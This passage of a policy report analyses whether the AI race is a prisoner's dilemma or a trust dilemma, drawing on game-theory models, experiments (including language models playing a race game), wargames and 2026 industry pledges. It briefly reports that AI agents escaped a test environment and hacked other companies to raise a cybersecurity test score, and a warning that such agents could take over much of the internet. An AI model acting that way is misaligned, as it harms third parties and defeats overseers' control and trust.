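Compared with mutual pausing, winning the race gains 2 points and a disaster loses 18, so the switch comes at 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same rule with a similar model. The switch comes at 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

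Fear of losing to a rival is the usual argument for racing, but in that model the harm from losing does not affect where the switch comes, because a developer has to fear losing only if it expects its rival to race. The harm does affect how much a developer must trust its rival before pausing makes sense. In the worked example, pausing gains 20q − 2 points if the rival also pauses and loses 2 − 2q if the rival races, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will pause is at least (1 − q)/(9q).

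| Chance of disaster | Race against a pausing rival | Both pause | Both race | Pause against a racing rival | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | Pausing never pays |
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 100% |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 63% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 5.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 | 44% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 5.0 | −1.8 | −3.2 | 26% |

Just above 10%, the game is technically a trust dilemma, but a developer would pause only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. So even if developers are racing, they may be in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma.

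According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Those estimates may put them in a trust dilemma, provided they think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. A reader objected that a particular leader may see it differently, because someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing in time to save them has a great deal to gain from getting it quickly. If winning gained 18 points instead of 2, the switch to a trust dilemma would come at a 50% chance of disaster.

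A smaller risk can still make the dilemma milder. At a 5% risk, the gain g falls from 1 to about 0.36, and the K index rises from 0.33 to 0.49. A similar rise in K increased cooperation by half in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. People may respond differently to a small chance of a huge loss than to a certain loss of the same average size, so the effect in a real race could be larger or smaller.

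### The case that racing always pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual argument against a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all mental work. On this argument, states might be better off if they all stopped, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts.

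The argument is strongest if states care mainly about their power relative to each other. Suppose a state subtracts half of its rival's points from its own. In the worked example, it would race against a pausing rival at any risk of disaster below 31%, rather than only below 10%. If it subtracts all of its rival's points, it would race at any risk below 100%, because a disaster leaves the two sides equal.

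But two states that cared only about relative power wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma either. They would be no happier if both paused than if both raced, so they would gain nothing from an agreement. They would also be indifferent between prospering together and being ruined together, which is hard to believe of any government. Caring about relative power therefore makes racing more attractive, but probably doesn't make it the best choice at every level of risk.

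Economics also gives a reason to expect a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls slowing automation "a futile goal given the incentives across firms and nations". It argues that when a company deploys AI without checking it properly, the company keeps the savings while much of the resulting harm falls on other people. In the worked example, a firm might count a disaster as 0 points rather than −13, because it can lose no more than its own business. It would then race against a pausing rival at any risk below 2/7, or about 29%.

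Catalini and colleagues want to change this by making companies pay for the harm their AI does, for instance through compulsory insurance. Firms would then stop wanting to race at a lower level of risk. But Catalini and colleagues also say private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, which matter most here.

### The case that the winner also loses

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that a race would then be so dangerous that even purely selfish states should prefer mutual restraint.

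One risk of racing to build AI is war. A nuclear power that expected a rival's project to make its own weapons useless might attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals were able to steal its results and keep up, but then racing would give it no lead.

A state that finished its project would still have to control the AI, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. Such dominance would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A sudden jump would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

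They conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, and that a state would break an agreement only if it thought the other side was doing so. Checks on compliance therefore wouldn't have to be perfect. They are much less hopeful about promises and penalties, because no realistic penalty could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

How reliably countries must be able to check compliance with an agreement depends on the risks, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, so the United States would have to be more than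 90% sure that China wasn't building superintelligence. That is a demanding standard, though Katzke and Futerman say the checking could be "far from perfect". If the risks of war and of a coup raised the total danger of building to 30%, being 70% sure would be enough.

States also dislike inspections that reveal military secrets. Coe and Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a more promising case because it would require enormous data centres that are easy to see and to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

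The argument is a good reply to someone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring sudden military dominance. It applies much less to a race in which AI brings gradual advantages, because both the prize and the danger would be smaller. It also depends on leaders on both sides seeing the dangers clearly.

### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Suppose the payoffs are those of the worked example, but country A puts the chance of disaster at 5% and country B puts it at 20%. By its own estimate, A is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by racing whatever B does. B is in a trust dilemma and would pause if A did. But if B knows what A thinks, it expects A to race, so it races too. Both would prefer that both paused, because when both race, A expects 2.2 points instead of 5, and B expects −0.2.

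Reassuring A about B's intentions doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds something similar in a model of dangerous competition, where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable.

If the two countries make this choice only once, B's willingness to pause doesn't help until A changes its mind about the risk. B could try to persuade A, but A has reason to be suspicious, because B would benefit from A's pausing even if the danger were small. Evidence that A can check for itself, or that comes from researchers it trusts, would probably be more convincing. If the countries make the choice repeatedly, with no known end, A might also hold back for fear that B will start racing, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

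Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also stress the need for a shared view of the risk. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their view, the United States and China can expect to cooperate only if both believe the danger of rushing outweighs the advantage of being first and each can check what the other is doing.

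### Leads, prizes and the number of racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race in which competing teams skimp on safety to go faster. Later models include more detail about what each side stands to gain or lose.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses between normal and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both are harmed. Suppose being first is worth 100 points more than being second, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 30% chance of beating one that does. If the other country doesn't accelerate, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20 points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm to each country is less than 20 points and a trust dilemma if it is more.

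They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and ends the game. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating still has a net advantage of 10 points in the final result. If each country must choose one policy and keep to it, the two can sustain restraint only if it brings more points than accelerating in the rounds before AGI arrives. Restraint must bring at least 1.1 more points per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 10 more if the chance is 50%. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as AGI gets close.

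The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues allows one state to be ahead. Each state chooses between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing to make its AI completely safe. One state eventually wins in either case. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both sides C.

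The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much luck is involved. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and the more capable state usually wins, and shows how large C must be for each outcome.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
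| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

If the states are evenly matched, the trust dilemma arises across a wide range of costs, but it disappears if one state is far ahead. A leader that will probably win anyway has little reason to take risks, while the laggard may see racing as its only chance. Trust doesn't help here, because the laggard would race even if it knew that the leader would pause.

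A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7 and the states are level in the race, they can sustain a pause once the loss from a catastrophe reaches 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win has almost the same effect.

These thresholds look low for a catastrophe that might include human extinction. But the model assumes that pausing removes all the risk, while a real pause might remove only some of it. It also treats the race as a single choice and assumes that both states have the same view of C. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 to argue that concern about losing control is rising, but these are weak evidence of what a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which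 has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects a race to AGI. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains.

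One firm can't prevent the disaster by leaving the race. As Dziuda puts it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Likewise, in the worked example with a 20% risk, both developers expect to lose by racing, but each would lose more by pausing alone. So developers need a way to stop together, as well as evidence that winning an unsafe race is a bad bet.

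One way is for a single firm to commit credibly to going slower. In this model, its rivals then slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. But fewer competitors may not always be safer. In the model Polborn published a year earlier, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The effect of adding competitors evidently depends on how a model represents the race, so neither result is a safe basis for deciding how many AI firms there should be.

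### Firms that can see each other's progress

Real developers can change speed at any time and respond to what rivals do, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit will slow down without being forced to.

Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one. Its profits grow as its own AI becomes more capable and shrink as its rival's does. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and preparation, advances at a constant speed θ (Fudenberg and Koh call it g, but this report uses g for the gain from defecting). While the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, and the risk can grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm races by going at full speed and paces by staying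 level with the threshold.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed makes them shrink at a rate β. A firm that paces itself progresses at a fraction θ of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − θ)(α − β). Both earn more by racing if the risk of disaster is lower than this, and both would rather pace if it is higher.

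A firm in the lead whose rival keeps racing faces a different comparison. By slowing down, it gives up growth of (1 − θ)α, and the rival's progress hurts it just as much either way. It gains from slowing down for a while only if the risk is higher than that. The two comparisons divide the possible levels of risk into three regions:

| Risk of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − θ)(α − β) | Only racing |
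| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − θ)α | Only pacing |

If the risk rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.

For example, let α be 30% a year and β 20%. If the safety threshold advances at half of full speed, only racing is stable when the yearly risk is below 5%, and only pacing is stable when it is above 15%. If the threshold advances at 80% of full speed, these limits fall to 2% and 6%. Faster safety research therefore makes firms more willing to pace themselves, because they give up less growth by waiting for it.

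None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. At low risk, the firms don't want to slow down even if they all do it together, although the public might want them to. They would be more willing to slow down if they counted harm to the public as well as lost profits. At intermediate risk, they are in a trust dilemma. If they start level with each other and with the safety threshold, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. A firm that speeds up gains no lasting advantage, because its rival sees this at once and speeds up too.

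In the middle region, the risk of slowing down first can be quite small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. The rival never slows down, but the first firm still ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

If the firms are already far above the threshold, however, they would have to pause for a long time, giving up growth while the risk continued. They may prefer to keep racing, even in the region where only pacing is stable. An agreement to slow down could therefore come too late to be in their interest.

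### Progress behind closed doors

The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's AI only when the rival releases it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can then race undetected for the whole delay and build a lead that it keeps. In the middle region, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. The table applies their formula to the example in which safety advances at half speed, assuming firms discount future profits at 15% a year.

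| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

With a longer delay, both firms would still prefer to pace, but each would gain by cheating. If the risk is above the upper limit, pacing can be stable however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that gets away with it. But racing is also stable at every level of risk once progress is hidden, so neither openness nor fear alone guarantees that firms will slow down.

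Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could have outside evaluators work in their laboratories and report on unreleased AI. This seems to conflict with the 2016 model, in which, as Roussel and colleagues describe it, teams that know too much about their rivals' progress are more likely to cause a disaster. The difference is that teams in the 2016 model choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close behind can cut corners on safety, but it can't reward the rival for slowing down or respond to a broken promise. Openness is more likely to help when developers have already agreed on a safe pace and can react quickly, and more likely to do harm when they have no agreement.

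### Which experiments apply

The laboratory results overstate how likely states are to cooperate if they care only about relative power, because people in a prisoner's dilemma gain something by cooperating with each other. The stronger players in Wildschut and Insko's experiment are a closer comparison. They had nothing to gain from mutual cooperation and usually defected.

If the risk of disaster is low but both sides would still prefer a mutual pause, the evidence on the prisoner's dilemma applies fairly directly, including the evidence that cooperation unravels.

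In a trust dilemma, knowing which round is last doesn't undermine cooperation. A player who expects the partner to cooperate in the last round does best by cooperating too, so backward induction doesn't rule out cooperation in earlier rounds. If the AI race were a trust dilemma, developers could keep an agreement without being resilient cooperators or worrying about their reputations. Simple announcements, which do little in a prisoner's dilemma, could also help.

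People can still fail to cooperate in a trust dilemma, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's games with no known last round may be the best guide to how often. When the chance of another round is high enough, choosing between grim trigger and always defect is a trust dilemma. Cooperation in these games tended to grow only when cooperating was the better choice for a player who gave their partner a 50% chance of cooperating. If developers behaved the same way in the worked example, a risk just above 10% would not be enough to stop the race, and it would have to be above about 18%. But the students who played these games learned whether to cooperate over dozens of them, and developers may get only one.

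The models with unequal players are harder to match with experiments, since most experiments gave both players the same payoffs. No player in those games was in the position of a laggard that would race against a pausing leader. For firms that can quickly see and respond to each other's moves, the closest evidence is the high cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's experiment. Firms that learn of each other's progress only at a product launch are more like the students Dal Bó and Fréchette studied, except that one firm might win before the other can respond.

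## How people behave in experiments built as AI races

An AI race may end with one developer winning outright, which could not happen in the repeated games described so far. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game that one of them could win. Their experiment is probably the most direct evidence on how people trade safety for speed when they have a rival, but the game differs in important ways from both an AI race and a prisoner's dilemma.

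### How the game works

Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy" (the instructions didn't mention AI). In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, and if they tied, each got 50.

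Players also earned a few points in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Those who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of one, depending on the version of the game, and those who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that chance. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and risk, but they couldn't talk.

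### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach only 60%. They also expected choices to depend on people's general attitude to risk. They measured this attitude by having each person pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

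Neither prediction held. People who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference. These are the rates from round 2 onwards:

| Maximum risk | People | Unsafe choices | Share of people from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

With samples of this size, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of a few points between the 60% and 90% versions, but they would probably have detected a 15-point difference.

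The researchers added the 10% version after noticing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. People chose Unsafe significantly more often in that version than in the other two, which suggests that they paid some attention to the risk. But the 10% version used a later wave of recruits from a different mix of countries, so the comparison is not very reliable. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk has no statistically significant effect.

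### Reacting to the rival

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that these 338 people made from round 2 onwards. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed models, for players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (log-odds coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). If such a player had an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe one.

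The size of the effect depends on the method of analysis. The preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout the game, gives a coefficient of only 0.28. An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and it just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

This behaviour looks like conditional cooperation in the standard game, but a purely selfish player might do the same. If both players otherwise choose Safe, a lead of half a step is enough to win the 100 points. A player whose rival has chosen Unsafe once therefore has to choose it once too to draw level.

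The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adding up the coefficients in the most detailed model shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each extra step a player is ahead:

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −7% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +19% |
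| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

If fear of falling behind were the main influence, all four figures should be negative. The −26% is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant when the model omits the player's round 1 choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler model with a single effect of position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model that a laggard will race even if the leader pauses.

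Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, found after the fact, and don't show that one move caused the next. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people act less safely. To test that, some people would have to develop the technology alone, with the same risk and prize.

### Whether the game is a dilemma

A single round of this game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two players who both choose Unsafe get 2 points each, while two who both choose Safe get 1. Each player also earns 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, so any reason for restraint must come from the setback at the end.

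If the race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, two players who always choose Safe split the prize and earn 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 50 + 18 = 68 each if they escape the setback, so they average 68 × (1 − maximum risk). Mutual safety is better for both only if the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

The table shows a player's average points for each combination of these two plans.

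| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In the 10% version, two players do slightly better if both race than if both hold back, so their 64% rate of Unsafe choices is hardly a failure to cooperate. With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, players who had to commit to always Safe or always Unsafe would be in a trust dilemma, because always Safe is the better reply to a rival who is always Safe. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only with a maximum risk between 13% and 51%, which none of the three versions had.

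But players could choose again in every round, which made Unsafe tempting again. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe only once in nine rounds wins outright and collects 110.4 points. Even in the 90% version, the chance of losing those points is only 10%, so this plan earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. One Unsafe choice therefore brings a large gain unless the rival responds in time. Two AI developers who were nearly level would face the same temptation if a slight lead were enough to win.

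The setback is also unlike the disasters people fear from AI. It can hurt only a player who took risks and then won or tied, so the winner's recklessness never harms the loser. If a disaster could ruin both sides, people might take fewer risks out of concern for each other, or they might take more because their own caution would no longer protect them. The experiment can't show which. The prize was also worth only £2.

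Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments should add monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown. Until then, the results mostly show how people race when they have no way to agree to stop.

### Language models in the same race

Leaders may increasingly ask AI systems for advice on decisions like these, so it matters whether such systems would choose as people do. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves and compared them with the people in the original experiment. (Fernández Domingos and Han worked on this study too.)

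| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73–83% |

People and the models differed more than their averages suggest. At every level of risk, some people almost always chose Safe, some almost always chose Unsafe, and the rest were spread in between. Most of the models stayed within a much narrower range. GPT-5.4-nano's average was within two points of the human average, but its choices had little to do with its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

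Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version. In each case, that matches whichever simple plan, always racing or never racing, earns a pair of players more. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still chose Unsafe 70% of the time in the 90% version, where two players who always race average 6.8 points and two who never race get 59.

If rival developers all relied on the same model, their decisions could become much more alike than those of people using their own judgement. This would help if the model reliably recommended restraint when the danger was high, but would be very harmful if it recommended racing. But Pham and colleagues had the models play the game themselves, not advise people, and a leader can ignore advice.

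A more worrying result came when Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the models' instructions about how the company's executive felt about risk, with six levels from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices. A chief executive who told an AI adviser that the firm was bold might therefore get a recommendation to race and mistake it for an independent judgement of the danger.

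Planners who use AI to stand in for an opponent have a related problem. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes testing AI in that role in a wargame about an Arctic crisis. If a model's play is as narrow as it was in the race experiment, planners could prepare for too few of the ways a real rival might react.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and rather old model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The seven models in the comparison may well have done better. But they played few games, and several were small, cheap versions, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what the most capable AI would do or recommend.

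### Role-playing the race

Role-play exercises include much of what these experiments leave out, such as negotiation, spying and military threats. The best-known exercise about AI races is Intelligence Rising, a board game that academics have been developing since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours.

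In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 AI race simulations over four years. They found that the companies in these games generally end up racing, and often stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players do reach international agreements, but it is often unclear whether these will hold.

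This is a plausible account of how cooperation might break down, and it fits the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe. But it consists of patterns the organisers noticed, so it can't be compared with the cooperation rates measured in laboratories. Even a careful count would cover only 43 games, and the designers kept refining the game over the years.

Players in such a game also bear none of the consequences. Someone who plays the president of China does what they think a Chinese president would do, so the result partly reflects what players already believe about world leaders. Players may race only because they have read that an AI race is inevitable.

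The designers' assumptions matter just as much. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. A participant in another exercise on the future of AI described two sessions. In the first, the scenario gave the United States a competent government that was very worried about AI. That government led an international pause, and humanity won easily. The AIs won easily in the other session, where China had such a government and the United States did not.

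RAND, where Flood and Dresher ran their experiment in 1950, now holds similar exercises for people closer to the real decisions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In one scenario, as RAND's Rich Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already built it. Participants then discuss the crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that the aim is to learn how the United States should prepare. That is a different question from whether two rivals would cooperate, which RAND could test by having its policymakers play both sides of a game with fixed rules and a disaster that ruins everyone, and repeating it often enough to count how many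 agreements hold.

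## Attempts by AI firms and governments to slow down together in 2026

Between June and December 2026, AI companies and governments tried several times to slow AI down together, or at least to agree on safeguards. Most of what they produced was non-binding statements. Some companies also promised to let outsiders check on them, which could help rivals trust each other if they ever agreed on a pace. None of these steps penalized racing, but four consumers sued over what they called an illegal agreement to slow down.

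| Date | What happened | What it added to the game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic says it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did | Cheap talk |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 people at AI companies ask for tools to slow AI down | Cheap talk |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI says it will too | A way to observe rivals |
| 14 September | President Trump attacks the idea of slowing down | Less prospect of a penalty for racing |
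| 18 September | Four consumers sue over an alleged slowdown agreement | A possible penalty for cooperating |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Cheap talk, with a promise of observation |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Cheap talk, with a promise to share news of incidents |
| 3 December | The six companies in the accord set dates for hiring auditors | A limited form of observation |

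### Calls for a way to stop together

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI, was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software. If AI became able to design its successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, people might lose control of it. Anthropic therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. If there were a way to verify that rivals had done so, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause."

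A conditional cooperator would make Anthropic's offer, but so could a company that planned to keep racing. Nobody can hold Anthropic to the offer, because a pause can't yet be verified.

Anthropic also explained why verification would be hard. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos. Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful, because superintelligence would need enormous data centres that are easy to see. Both views may be right, since a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers.

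The offer fits a trust dilemma. But Anthropic also described a prisoner's dilemma when it called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a company that carried on while others paused could take the lead. Which dilemma the companies face may depend, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, on whether they can hide their progress.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,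 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

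This was cheap talk too. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, and most of the others had no power to commit their employers. It may still have helped, because in experiments talk works mainly by improving people's guesses about what others will do. A manager at OpenAI who had assumed that nobody at Anthropic or Google would slow down now had some reason to think otherwise.

The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone, and Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But a company that slows down alone also loses in a trust dilemma, so the complaint doesn't show which game the companies are in. The remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that pacing is "in everyone's interest" doesn't show this either.

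### Letting outsiders watch

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must start slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause when others called for one in 2023, because the models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

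His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

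Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, also lists Google's AI laboratory, which Demis Hassabis runs, as a supporter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July Hassabis had already come close to the others' position on outside testing.

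The evaluators are the most useful result of the year's efforts. Anthropic gives its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. A company that planned to cheat would be reluctant to grant that right, so granting it is better evidence of good faith than a promise. Doing so is also close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend for making hidden progress visible. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

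Evaluators can report whether a company has kept to an agreed pace only if the companies have agreed on one. Altman agreed to match Anthropic's evaluators, but not its speed. A company could follow all its own safety rules, with evaluators working in its offices, and still develop AI as fast as it can.

### The antitrust problem

To agree on a pace, the companies would have to discuss it with each other, which could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because rivals who agree to hold back usually harm their customers. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver. Governments would only need to permit the talks and could leave the companies to hold them.

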